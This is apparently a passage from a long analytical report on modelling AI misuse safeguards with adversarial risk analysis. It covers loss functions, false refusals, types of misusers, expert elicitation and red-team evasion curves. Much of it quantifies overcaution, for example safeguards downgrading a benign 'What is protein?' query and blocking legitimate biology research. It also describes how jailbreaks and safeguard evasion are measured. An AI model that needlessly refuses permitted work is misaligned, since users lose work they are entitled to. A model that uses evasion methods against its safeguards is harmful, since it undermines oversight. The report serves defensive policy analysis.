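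If the threshold is lax, secrecy lowers the overall chance of a successful attack from 90% to 69%. If it is strict, secrecy raises that chance from zero to about 8%, because a misuser who knew it was strict would not have tried. Secrecy therefore helps the developer in this example only when the threshold is lax. A real developer might still keep a strict threshold secret, since misusers who knew exactly where it was could word their requests to fall just short of it.

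Bans and patches come after an attack, and analysts represent them with the defend-attack-defend template. The defender chooses d₁, the attacker responds with a, an outcome s follows, and the defender then makes a second choice, d₂. The study of the shipowner and the pirates used this structure. To value a first move, the defender assumes that it will make the best available second move:

ψ_D(d₁, a) = Σ_s p_D(s|d₁, a) · max_{d₂} u_D(d₁, a, s, d₂)

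In the standard template, the defender knows the attack and its outcome before choosing d₂. A developer knows only about the misuse it detects and can't make a second move against the rest, so it also has to estimate the probability of detection for each package. Misusers may also anticipate the second move. Someone who expects a ban within a week may hurry or never start.

Leaving out the second move can reverse a ranking. Suppose one package has strong classifiers but no monitoring, and misusers have a 10% chance of breaking it during the year. Another has weaker classifiers but good monitoring, and the chance is 30%. A breach of the unmonitored package lasts 180 days on average, while a breach of the monitored one lasts 20 days before the developer patches it. The monitored package is three times as likely to be broken, but its expected time under attack is 6 days, compared with 18 days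 for the unmonitored one.

How much the developer's second move matters depends on the kind of misuse. Someone who needs a single answer about a toxin may get it before anyone looks at the logs, and in that case the defend-attack template is good enough. A fraud ring that needs the model every day loses most of its gains if the developer bans it in the first week and the ring can't get back in. A developer that faces both would combine the templates, with identity checks in d₁, thresholds in V, and bans and patches in d₂.

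The classifier that Anthropic trained after the Amazon report was a second move (d₂). It was ready less than three weeks after the export controls, but it increased false refusals, so d₂ also causes losses. Anthropic has also proposed deciding some second moves in advance. For the most severe class of jailbreak, it would begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirmed the severity.

### The loss function

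The developer's utility is its loss with the sign reversed. One workable loss function, covering a fixed period such as a year, is:

L(d, a, s) = H(s) + F(d) + R(d) + I(d) + J(d, s)

H is the harm from misuse, F the burden of false refusals, R the running costs, I the burden of identity checks on legitimate users, and J the developer's legal exposure. If there are many misusers, the developer adds up H across them but counts F, R and I once. The terms need a common unit, usually money, so the developer has to put a price on injuries and deaths.

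A severity score must be converted before it can be used as H, the harm from misuse. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks runs from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. If "several" means five, one level-4 jailbreak is as bad as 125 at level 1, so averaging the scores would badly understate the rare disasters. The developer should also not treat every blocked request as harmless, because a weaker model may answer it instead. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model.

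**False refusals.** Anthropic's figure for Fable 5, under 5% of sessions, counts all triggers, including the correct ones, and doesn't measure how much each interruption harmed the user. Some did almost no harm. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* mentions that the question "What is protein?" once triggered a downgrade to a weaker model, which could presumably answer it just as well. But even after the August update, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, because it still switched to a weaker model for virology, toxicology and molecular design.

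A few expensive interruptions can outweigh many cheap ones. Suppose a package of safeguards interrupts 40,000 legitimate sessions. If 99% of the interruptions cost the user 50 cents each and the other 1% cost a researcher $500 each, the cheap ones add up to about $20,000 and the expensive ones to $200,000.

Comparing how well people or models complete tasks with and without the safeguards gives a better idea of the burden than counting how often the safeguards trigger. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, but paddo notes that Anthropic's results show a 5.1-point gap between them on Terminal-Bench, a coding benchmark, because unrelated tasks triggered cybersecurity safeguards. A benchmark gap still has to be converted into a monetary cost, and the tasks may not resemble what customers do.

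Some false refusals also cost users money. As of September 2026, Anthropic charged for requests that its biology classifiers and two other kinds of classifier blocked before the model produced any output. It did this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and chose the categories where its false positive rates were lowest. The charge adds to the evasion cost of a misuser who sends thousands of automated attempts, but legitimate users who trip the same classifiers also pay it.

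Withholding the model is the extreme case of F, since it has the same effect as refusing every legitimate request. Each user loses the difference between what the new model would have done for them and what the best available alternative does.

A developer that runs classifiers on every request pays for them however few misusers there are. Suppose a session uses 20,000 tokens (short chunks of text) of input and 2,000 of output. At Fable 5.2's launch prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the session costs 24 cents. If classifiers added 5% to that, an invented figure, a million sessions would cost an extra $12,000. If one session in every 10,000 came from a misuser, the developer would spend $120 on classifiers per misuser session, whether or not they caught it.

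Staff time may be the larger expense. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5 by moving people from other teams. Nolan reports that in November it was moving more than 100 further employees from the teams that build its models, as part of a wider shift to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The company also loses the work those people would otherwise have done, though only part of that loss is due to safeguards against misuse.

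Identity checks burden legitimate users in two ways. People who have no suitable ID, or won't hand it over, lose every use of the model that requires it, which is usually worse than an occasional false refusal. People who comply give up some privacy and risk having their documents stolen. To use invented figures, if a leak has a 1% chance of happening each year and would do $50 of harm to each of a million users, the expected cost is $500,000 a year. A developer that leaves this cost out of its analysis is in effect assuming it is zero.

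**Legal exposure** depends on both the package and the outcome, because a court may treat the same harm differently if the developer took reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should be liable for harms they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, and that complying with AI legislation should not protect them. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability alone is not enough because the incentives are misaligned.

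The developer has to avoid counting the same harm twice. If H already includes the full harm to victims, compensating them shifts part of that loss to the developer without adding to the total. Legal fees and lost business do add to the total. A developer that counted only its own losses would ignore any harm for which nobody could successfully sue.

Legal exposure can also be out of proportion to harm. Anthropic said the technique in the Amazon report gave access only to routine defensive work, but the export controls that followed kept Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks.

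### Whether to count displaced harm

The definition of H must also settle how to count harm by misusers who go elsewhere. Suppose a misuser would do 10 units of harm with the developer's model and 6 with a rival's. If the developer counts only the harm done with its own model, turning this misuser away appears to prevent 10 units. The true reduction is 4, because the other 6 are displaced to the rival's model.

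A developer can correct for this by counting only added harm, the harm its model makes possible beyond what the misuser could have done anyway. Anthropic's severity scale works this way, which is why Log4Shell would score zero today. This lets the developer concentrate on abilities that misusers can't get elsewhere and spares legitimate users some pointless refusals. Anthropic gives this reason for letting Fable 5 find vulnerabilities that many other models can find, since defenders need to find and fix them too. A developer can also test for added harm by giving several models the same task, without having to predict where misusers will go.

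How much harm a model adds depends on which tools count as already available. When Anthropic checked the Amazon technique, its comparison included other companies' models, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, and several of its own Claude models. If a developer's earlier releases are part of the baseline, each release makes the next one look less harmful. Similarly, ten developers could release equally dangerous models in the same month, and each could correctly say that its own model added no danger beyond that of the other nine.

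Alternatively, the developer can count all the harm that follows from its choice of package, whichever tool the misuser uses. This fits expected utility, which ranks options by their consequences, and fraud victims are no better off if the fraudster used a different chatbot. In the simple example, this method gives the same answer as counting only added harm, because total harm falls from 10 to 6 when the developer turns the misuser away.

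Counting all harm and comparing models on the same task give different results when a package of safeguards changes what happens outside the developer's own service. A strict package might send misusers to a model that nobody monitors, where no one can ban them or warn their targets. It might also stop defenders from fixing flaws that attackers then exploit with other tools. Only the count of all harm includes these effects.

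The difficulty is that the developer now has to forecast what misusers will do with products it doesn't control, and some models are easier to jailbreak than others. The developer could also excuse almost any weak safeguard by assuming that misusers would easily find a substitute. Some people will object on moral grounds, because they think a company is more responsible for harm done with its own product than for harm it merely failed to prevent.

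Probability theory can't settle that disagreement. The developer should therefore choose a way of counting, and list the tools in its baseline, before it calculates anything. Otherwise it could try each way of counting and keep the one that favours the package it already wanted.

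## Describing the possible misusers and how many there are

How much harm a safeguard package prevents depends on who is trying to cause it. The ARA simulation draws attackers from F, the distribution over types, as though the defender faced a single attacker of unknown type. A developer faces many misusers at once, so it also has to estimate how many there are of each type. It can then forecast the number of attempts in a year under package d:

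A(d) = Σ_τ N_τ · p_D(try|d, τ) · k_τ

N_τ is the number of people or groups of type τ who would try to misuse the model if it had no safeguards. p_D(try|d, τ) is the share of them who still try under package d, and k_τ is the number of attempts each one makes.

N_τ must count the groups that would try without safeguards, so that deterrence isn't counted twice. Suppose 200 groups would try without safeguards and 40% of them, or 80, would still try with identity checks. Experts who are asked how many groups will attack a model with identity checks should answer 80. If the developer used that answer as N_τ and multiplied it by 40% again, the result would be 32, which would overstate how much the checks deter.

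### Five types and seven traits

A misuser's utility function includes their goal and how much they value success. Money, skill and patience limit which attacks they can attempt and how often those attacks work. Fear of exposure determines how much a ban or an arrest would hurt them, and their alternatives determine what they would gain by switching from this model to something else.

| | Curious testers | Opportunists | Skilled criminals | State groups | Lone actors seeking mass harm |
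|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | See what the model will do | Quick money or revenge | Regular income | Spying or sabotage | Mass casualties |
| Value of success | Fun, attention, sometimes a job | Usually thousands of dollars | About $100,000 or more per ransom | Very high, hard to price | Extreme, to them |
| Money | Little | Up to $1,000 | $10,000 to $1 million | Millions | Usually little |
| Skill | Mixed | Low | High | Very high | Usually low, rarely expert |
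| Patience | Hours | Days | Months | Months to years | Unknown |
| Fear of exposure | Low | Moderate | Moderate | Low for arrest, high for loss of secrecy | High before an attack, low after |
| Alternatives | Any other model | Weaker models, ready-made kits | Rented malware, hired help | Own staff and tools | Few |

The budgets for opportunists and skilled criminals, and the size of the ransoms, come from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which adapts a scale of hacking operations from the research institute RAND. The lowest level is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. A higher level is a gang of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. Most of the other entries are rough judgements that a developer should replace with its own.

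For the simulation, the developer has to turn each entry into a probability distribution. It might decide, for example, that 80% of skilled criminal groups have between $10,000 and $1 million to spend, with a median of $100,000. It should also correlate money with skill, because groups with more money can usually hire more skilled people. Drawing the two independently would produce too many highly skilled groups with little money.

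AI companies' safety frameworks tend to describe attackers mainly by skill. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists several examples. Amazon's framework refers to someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of hacking, and the AI company Magic's describes a talented computer science student with three months and $1 million of computing power. These descriptions help judge what a person could do with a model, but a forecast also requires an estimate of how many such people want to do it.

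### People who jailbreak for fun or for work

*Summon a Demon and Bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) provides some of the most detailed evidence on curious testers. It draws on interviews with 28 people who attacked language models, conducted in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. They included security professionals, academics, an artist and someone who worked in inventory at a cannabis farm. Most attacked models for fun. Many also worried about what would happen if nobody tested the models openly, and many liked the attention they got for posting a good example. Some did it for a living, and one hoped to be hired to do it.

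In long, frank conversations, Inie and colleagues saw no sign that any of the 28 wanted to break the law, but a classifier would have labelled some of their requests as criminal. The games they described included getting a model to explain how to cook methamphetamine and getting it to suggest crimes or ways of evading tax. A developer that treated every such request as an attempted crime would put far too many people in the criminal columns of the table.

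However, the interviews can't show what share of jailbreakers are harmless. Inie and colleagues first approached people who had discussed or demonstrated attacks online, then asked them to suggest others, which is unlikely to reach fraudsters. They also defined the activity as non-malicious. Even if they had picked 28 jailbreakers at random and found no criminals, the true share of criminals could still have been 10%, since a random sample of that size would then include none about 5% of the time.

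Curious testers have harmless motives but are still relevant to the loss function, because they post their jailbreaks on social media and in chat groups, where people with worse motives can copy them. One participant had received a complaint that publicising jailbreaks was making them a craze. But developers also used these posts to find holes in their models. A developer could therefore assign each published jailbreak a loss for the misusers it helps and a benefit for the patch it makes possible.

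### Threat reports and criminal markets

Much of the evidence about criminals and state groups comes from developers' reports on accounts they have banned. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases that Anthropic reported in 2025. Early that year, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month, with ransom demands of up to $500,000. By November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group that used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign.

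The extortionist is hard to place in the table because they had the skills of an opportunist but made the ransom demands of a professional gang. Such cases may be getting more common. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (June 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity over the previous year. Anthropic concluded that high-risk actors no longer differ from low-risk ones in technical skill, but in orchestration, roughly how well they combine AI tools into a working operation. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) likewise describes attackers moving from basic prompting to autonomous systems of several AI agents.

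A developer should therefore record a misuser's skill without the model and separately estimate how much the model adds under each package of safeguards. For example, if a package blocks the writing of exploits, an opportunist who relied on the model for them has little skill again, while a state group loses much less.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some of the culprits were criminals after money or groups that Anthropic suspected of working for a state. Others were companies that sell spyware, government propaganda bodies and people with political motives, none of which fit neatly into the five types. CyberScoop highlighted a case in which Chinese undergraduates ran a workshop for producing exploits. A developer could add types for such misusers if it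 has enough evidence, but otherwise splitting the types more finely will mostly add guesses.

These reports are good evidence that certain kinds of misuser exist, but poor evidence of how common they are. Anthropic calls the September cases "the most notable and novel" it had found and warns that they are not typical. It chose the 832 accounts because it had enough detail about them. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* reports 13,873 recorded actions, or about 17 per account, so someone who asked for one piece of malware and left would probably not have been included. The reports also can't include anyone Anthropic failed to detect, and one group may hold many accounts.

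All the misuse in the September report involved models less capable than Fable 5, except for one case of illicit distillation (training a model on another model's outputs without permission). This is only weak evidence that Fable 5's safeguards keep misusers away, because the model was available for only a small part of the period the report covers.

If the developer can estimate its detection rate for each type, it can correct for some of this bias by dividing the number it caught by that rate. Suppose it bans 450 opportunists and 18 skilled criminals. If it detects half of the opportunists and a fifth of the criminals, there were 900 opportunists and 90 criminals, so criminals make up one in 11 of all misusers, compared with one in 26 of those banned. If it detects only 2% of the criminals, there were 900 of them, as many as the opportunists. The developer can't work out from the bans alone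 which of these detection rates is right.

Criminal markets provide evidence that doesn't depend on a developer catching anyone. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* cites a British government finding that criminal forums usually have a working exploit within a week of a software patch's release. This is useful for the table's last row because it shows how quickly criminals can get help without a language model. The paper also reports a claim from a workshop with security experts that eight brokers post 80% of all offers to sell access to hacked networks. If there were 100 brokers, each of those eight would post about 46 times as many offers as each of the others. A safeguard that stopped every broker except those eight would affect only 20% of offers, so the average broker is a poor guide to k_τ.

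Forum data are also biased, because they cover only what people advertise and sellers have reasons to exaggerate. They miss groups that break into networks for their own use. Court cases tend to overstate how much a typical crime earns, because a theft of $2,000 is much less likely to reach the courts or the news than a large one. The paper's examples of amateur invoice fraud include a man who diverted $470,000 and a couple who took $2.8 million.

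### Asking experts

No source gives the numbers directly, so a developer has to ask people who know the field. Expert elicitation is a structured way to turn their judgements into probabilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts first estimate alone, then compare their reasons in a group, then revise their estimates privately. For each quantity, they give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. Letting experts choose their own confidence level tends to reduce overconfidence.

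Murray and colleagues combine the experts' answers by simulation. In each run, they pick one expert at random and draw every quantity from that expert's ranges, so each expert's estimates stay together. Suppose one expert expects 10 attackers with a 1% success rate and another expects 1,000 attackers with a 10% success rate. They expect 0.1 and 100 successful attacks respectively, which average about 50. Averaging each quantity across the experts before multiplying would give 505 × 5.5%, or about 28, because it ignores that the expert who expects more attackers also expects a higher success rate.

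The developer also has to decide whether to ask for the probability of an attack directly or, as in ARA, to work it out from judgments about the attacker's goals and beliefs. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios, Ríos Insua and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that compared the two methods.

Researchers asked 96 members of the public about three decisions that well-known people might make within 30 days. One was whether Theresa May, then the British prime minister, would call an election. Participants first directly estimated the probability that she would. They then estimated p_B, the lowest chance of winning at which she would call one, and p_C, her actual chance of winning. Their pay depended partly on how accurate their forecasts were.

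Gomez and colleagues turned each pair of answers into a forecast in four ways:

- **Strict expected utility:** 100% if p_C is above p_B, 0% if it is below, and 50% if they are equal.
- **ARA:** Φ((p_C − p_B)/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s measures how unsure the forecaster is.
- **Ratio rule:** p_C/(p_C + p_B).
- **Logit rule:** e^p_C/(e^p_C + e^p_B).

If a participant thought May needed a 40% chance of winning to call an election and had a 60% chance, the strict rule would forecast a 100% chance of an election. The ratio rule would forecast 60% and the logit rule 55%. ARA would forecast 84% for a fairly confident forecaster (s = 0.2) and 66% for a less confident one (s = 0.5).

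Forecasts from the strict rule were less accurate than the direct guesses. The other three methods beat the direct guesses and were about equally accurate. The strict rule treats rough answers as exact, so its forecasts are confident but often badly wrong. A developer that asks experts for components should therefore keep their uncertainty about each one and allow for misusers who don't choose their best option.

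The gain may come mostly from pulling forecasts towards 50%, rather than from thinking about the other side's decision. With answers between 0 and 1, the logit rule cannot give a forecast below 27% or above 73%, and pulling a poor forecaster's guesses towards 50% usually improves them. Gomez and colleagues found that the methods helped the worst forecasters and hurt the best, which fits this explanation. A fairer test would also have pulled the direct guesses towards 50%.

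About half of the forecasts built from components were still worse than answering 50% every time. Nearly 64% of participants gave at least one direct guess that contradicted their own components, for example calling an election unlikely while putting May's chance of winning above the level she would need to call one. Gomez and colleagues then averaged the component-based forecasts of only the participants who had been consistent on all three questions, and this average did better than always answering 50%. But the participants were not security experts, none of the questions was about security, and the forecasts were tested against only three outcomes, however many people answered.

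Asking about components saves work, though the experiment didn't test this. With five types of misuser and six safeguard packages, a developer that asked for attack probabilities directly would need 30 of them, and new ones whenever it changed a package. But the value of a ransom to a gang and the gang's fear of arrest stay much the same across packages, so the developer can ask about these once and re-estimate only what each package changes, such as the chance of success and the evasion cost.

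### Where the experts disagreed

The most relevant elicitation so far is in two December 2025 papers from SaferAI. Murray and colleagues set out the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Both papers break risk into the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the chance an attempt succeeds and the harm from each success. This breakdown matches what a developer needs for N_τ and k_τ. The estimates also leave out the effect of safeguards, as N_τ should, because they assume attackers have full use of the model's dangerous abilities.

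Human experts made estimates for only one of the nine scenarios. In that scenario, a gang of about ten people attacks small and medium-sized firms with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to estimate how ten quantities would change if attackers had an AI model at each of five levels of ability, or 50 sets of estimates per round.

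Before AI, the gang in the scenario has a 60% chance of getting into a network, a 50% chance of then running its software, 70% of gaining wider privileges, 65% of spreading through the network, 80% of deploying the ransomware and about 30% of getting paid. Each figure assumes that the previous step worked, so the chance of completing all six is their product, about 3%. If the average ransom is $100,000, an attempt is worth around $3,300 to the gang before costs. A safeguard that added more than this to the cost of every attempt would make the attacks unprofitable, but only if the gang had no substitute for the model and couldn't reuse one jailbreak many times.

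The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of actors, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't go above 100%, while a number of attackers has no upper limit. But they also disagreed about what limits crime. Some thought the main barrier to joining the ransomware business is social. LockBit, a group that supplied ransomware to other gangs, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, which AI doesn't help with. Others expected newcomers to work alone with old, freely available ransomware, especially in countries with weak law enforcement. Another argument was that existing gangs, of which the scenario assumed about 200, would switch to this kind of attack.

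Some experts stressed that AI can automate the slowest technical work, which could let each gang attack more often. Others doubted that gangs would want to attack much more often, because more attacks draw more police attention. A developer can represent this disagreement in its model by treating gangs' fear of exposure as uncertain. In simulated runs where gangs fear the police, reducing the work per attack will raise k_τ only a little.

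One of the largest disagreements about success rates was over whether a model that is good at hacking would also help a gang get paid. Some experts thought it could find more damaging data and write more persuasive demands. Others replied that whether a victim pays depends largely on company policy, and that police negotiators would outmatch the AI.

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model playing five experts. On the ransomware scenario, its estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times as large as the model's. Simulated experts might therefore save a developer time in estimating success rates, but they are least reliable on the number of misusers, where human experts also disagree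 most.

Both papers also assume that the number of actors does not depend on the chance of success, although Murray and colleagues point out that more people might try if attacks worked more often. ARA includes this dependence through p_D(try|d, τ).

### Rare actors who could cause extreme harm

The number of lone actors seeking mass harm is the hardest to estimate, because there are hardly any known cases. In September 2026 the US radio station WDBO carried a report that Anthropic had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons. Such research may also have a peaceful purpose, so blocking it is weak evidence of how many people want to kill on a large scale.

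Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on the risk. If attacks happen at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). For example, if a certain kind of attack happened once every 10 years on average, the chance of seeing none in 30 years would be only 5%. If 30 years have passed without one, the true rate was probably lower than one every 10 years.

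How far the estimated rate falls below the upper bound depends heavily on the prior, which is the developer's belief before looking at the record. A common prior for rates is the gamma distribution, with a shape a and a strength b measured in years. After T years without an attack, the estimated rate is a/(b + T). Statisticians use both a = 1 and a = 0.5 to represent near-ignorance. If b is close to zero, so that the prior carries little weight, then after 30 years without an attack the first value gives 3.3% a year and the second gives half that, 1.7%.

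A more serious problem is that most of the quiet years came before AI models could help attackers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes a related difficulty with attacks that have never happened. If the starting rate is zero, AI's effect can't be expressed as a multiple of it, so experts have to estimate the new rate directly.

A developer can do this by breaking the rate into parts. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out such an attack, one in 1,000 of them has the skill, and each person with both the intent and the skill has a 2% chance of succeeding each year. The rate is then 0.02 a year, and the probability of 30 years without a successful attack is 55%. If one in 100 had the skill, the rate would be 0.2 a year and that probability would be only 0.25%, so at least one of the figures would have to be too high. The record can thus rule out some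 combinations for the past, but not the possibility that a new model will raise the share of people with the skill from one in 1,000 to one in 100.

Experts have to estimate that increase. Murray and colleagues cite a similar approach by Righetti and Halstead, who estimated how much the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would rise if, for example, AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza.

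The result will still be very uncertain, and the upper end of the range can dominate the analysis. Suppose all other misuse costs $50 million a year, and the developer thinks the yearly chance that someone uses its model to cause $1 trillion of harm is between one in a million and one in 1,000. If it spreads its probability evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, its median estimate is about one in 32,000, which implies an expected harm of about $32 million a year. Averaging over the whole distribution gives about $145 million a year, nearly three times the cost of all other misuse. Half of that comes from the top tenth of the distribution, where the yearly chance is above one in 2,000.

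The size of the harm may also have a long tail. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates risk when a few disasters account for most of the damage, because they ask experts about averages. They recommend modelling such disasters separately. One reason to do so is that a simulation can easily miss them. If the average chance of a catastrophe is one in 7,000 a year, a simulation of 1,000 separate years has an 87% chance of containing none, and would then put the expected harm from this type at zero. The developer should instead calculate the expected harm for each simulated probability and average the results.

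The developer should also work out how high the probability has to be to change the decision. If a stricter package costs legitimate users an extra $20 million a year and halves the chance of the trillion-dollar attack, it is worth having when the yearly chance without it is above one in 25,000. Under the same spread of beliefs, the developer thinks the true chance is slightly more likely than not to be below that threshold. The stricter package still has the higher expected utility, because the average chance is about one in 7,000.

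## Estimating what it takes to get past the safeguards

To forecast how many misusers of each type will still try under a given package of safeguards, a developer needs to know how much time or money a misuser must spend to get past it and how likely the effort is to succeed. Most of the evidence comes from red teams, people who attack a model's safeguards with the developer's permission. Red-teamers are usually experts, so the developer has to adjust their results before applying them to an opportunist or a criminal gang.

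### From red-team sessions to evasion curves

Clymer and colleagues describe a procedure for measuring how long it takes to evade safeguards. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that covers the steps a real misuser would need help with. Each red-teamer then tries to get the requests answered, in any order and with any wording. Each answer gets a score from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. The developer plots an evasion curve for each red-teamer, showing the requests answered against the time spent. It uses these curves to estimate E(r), the total time a misuser must spend on evasion to get r requests answered.

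A half-hearted red team would make the safeguards look stronger than they are. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose paying bonuses for successful evasion, dropping weak performers and barring red-teamers from owning shares in the developer, since a shareholder may want the model to pass. Red-teamers would also have any resources a novice could get, including a cash budget and jailbreaks sold on the black market.

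Bans would interrupt these sessions and make the results erratic, so the developer measures their effect separately. During the main test, it tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A different team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods that the team can't use. Suppose a red-teamer gets 50 requests answered in 25 hours and would have lost four accounts. If each new account takes 10 hours to obtain, getting past the safeguards takes 65 hours in total.

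The shape of the curve matters as well as its height, because misusers need different amounts of help. A universal jailbreak may take a month to find and then work on every request, while narrow jailbreaks take some effort for each request. Suppose that 50 answers take 30 days of evasion either way. Someone who needs only five answers would still spend 30 days looking for a universal jailbreak, but only three days on narrow ones. Using only the time to find a universal jailbreak would therefore badly overstate the effort required of a misuser who needs very little help.

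### The uplift model

To turn evasion curves into an estimate of harm, Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model. It covers novices, whom they define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, attempting one kind of large-scale harm. The developer supplies these inputs, mostly from expert judgement and tests of the model's abilities:

- m, the expected number of attempts a year, and h, the average harm from a successful one.
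- f_T(t), the "willingness to pay" distribution, which describes how long novices will keep at an attempt.
- p_none(t) and p_pre(t), the chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds without the AI model and with an unsafeguarded version of it. These are the time-cost curves.
- Q, the number of harmful requests a novice makes per day when nothing blocks them.

Expected yearly harm without the AI model is the chance of success averaged over how long novices last, times the number of attempts and the harm from each success:

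R_none = m · h · ∫ p_none(t) · f_T(t) dt

The harm with the safeguarded model, R_post, has the same form but uses a new curve, p_post. Making r requests takes r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them. The model assumes that a novice who has r answers is equally close to success in both cases, so

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The uplift is R_post − R_none, the harm that releasing the safeguarded model adds.

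Suppose a novice needs 50 answers and makes five requests a day. Without safeguards this takes 10 days. If evading the safeguards adds 30 days, it takes 40. Suppose also that the time novices keep trying before they give up follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 days, so the share who last at least t days is e^(−t/20). The safeguards then reduce the share who last long enough from 61% to 14%.

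Suppose that 100 novices make an attempt each year, that those who finish have a 20% chance of success, and that each success does $1 million of harm. With these shares, expected harm is $12.1 million a year with the unsafeguarded model and $2.7 million with the safeguarded one. If the same work would take 60 days without AI, 5% of novices would finish it, and expected harm would be $1.0 million a year. The safeguarded model's uplift is therefore about $1.7 million a year.

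The published formula for R_none contains p_pre instead of p_none. This appears to be a misprint, because Clymer and colleagues define p_none as the curve for this case but don't use it in any formula. Safeguards only slow novices down, so R_post can't be higher than the harm from an unsafeguarded model, and the uplift under the published formula could never be positive. In the example it would be −$9.4 million, which would mean that releasing the model prevented harm.

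E(r) varies from person to person, and a developer that replaced it with its average could make a large mistake. Suppose half of novices evade the safeguards at once and the other half need 60 days. The average is 30 days, but 32% of novices persist long enough to finish, compared with 14% if every novice needed 30 days. The share is higher because those who evade the safeguards at once finish almost as often as they would without safeguards. The simulation should therefore draw a different evasion curve for each misuser.

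### The six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model:

1. Novices can cause large-scale harm only if they spend at least two weeks on an attempt.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. The AI model affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
5. Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards.
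6. They aim for a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more.

They acknowledge that some of these are false, but say that a developer can make all of them conservative, meaning that any error overstates the risk. (The 10-day attempt above breaks the two-week rule to keep the numbers simple.)

The two-week minimum leaves out a lot of fraud and hacking, where a few answers may be enough. Clymer and colleagues say their approach is hard to justify for such cases. Attempts are also not independent if one misuser shares a jailbreak with others, although the safety case simulates the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak.

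Assuming that novices keep to the same requests could easily understate the risk. When each answer takes effort, a sensible misuser will ask only for what matters most. Suppose 15 of the 50 answers provide most of the benefit, and evasion takes 0.6 days per answer. The shorter list takes 12 days instead of 40, and 55% of novices last 12 days. Each attempt would be somewhat less likely to succeed, but four times as many novices would last long enough to make one.

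### What the model leaves out

In the uplift model, safeguards don't affect how many people make an attempt. A novice with 15 days of patience starts a 40-day task, works for 15 days and gives up. In ARA, a misuser who can foresee that outcome compares the options before starting. Suppose each day of work costs the misuser $200 and a finished attempt has a 20% chance of success. A 10-day task is then worth starting only if the misuser values success at more than $10,000. For a 40-day task, the threshold is $40,000.

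The larger problem is that misusers can switch to another model. Without that option, it would make little difference to victims whether they gave up early or never started. *Security Stress Test* (2026), published by the research organisation FAR.AI in May, reports that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 98–100% of tests in every area of harm. A public jailbreak for the previous version worked unchanged.

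Suppose a misuser could do the same work in 15 days with a less capable model that is easy to jailbreak. The safeguarded model would take 40 days, so misusers would switch, and 47% would last long enough to finish. The safeguards would then reduce the share who finish from 61% to 47%, not to 14%.

To allow for this, the uplift formula should let each misuser take the fastest available route. If a developer only includes the rival model in p_none, the formula compares 14% with 47% and gives a negative uplift, because it assumes that misusers stick with the safeguarded model even when they have a faster option. With the correction, the uplift in this example is zero, because misusers would not choose to use the newly released model.

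The ARA simulation also needs the developer's best estimate of evasion time, with a range around it, whereas a safety case can use a cautious estimate. A safety case compares risk with a fixed limit, so overestimating the risk errs on the side of caution. ARA weighs the harm against false refusals and other drawbacks, so an overestimate can lead the developer to choose a package that is too strict. If evasion takes 60 days but a very skilled red team's results suggest 30, the developer will overestimate the harm under that package by a factor of about 4.5. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative tests could raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

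### Success over repeated tries

If every try at a request has the same chance p of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in N tries is

1 − (1 − p)^N

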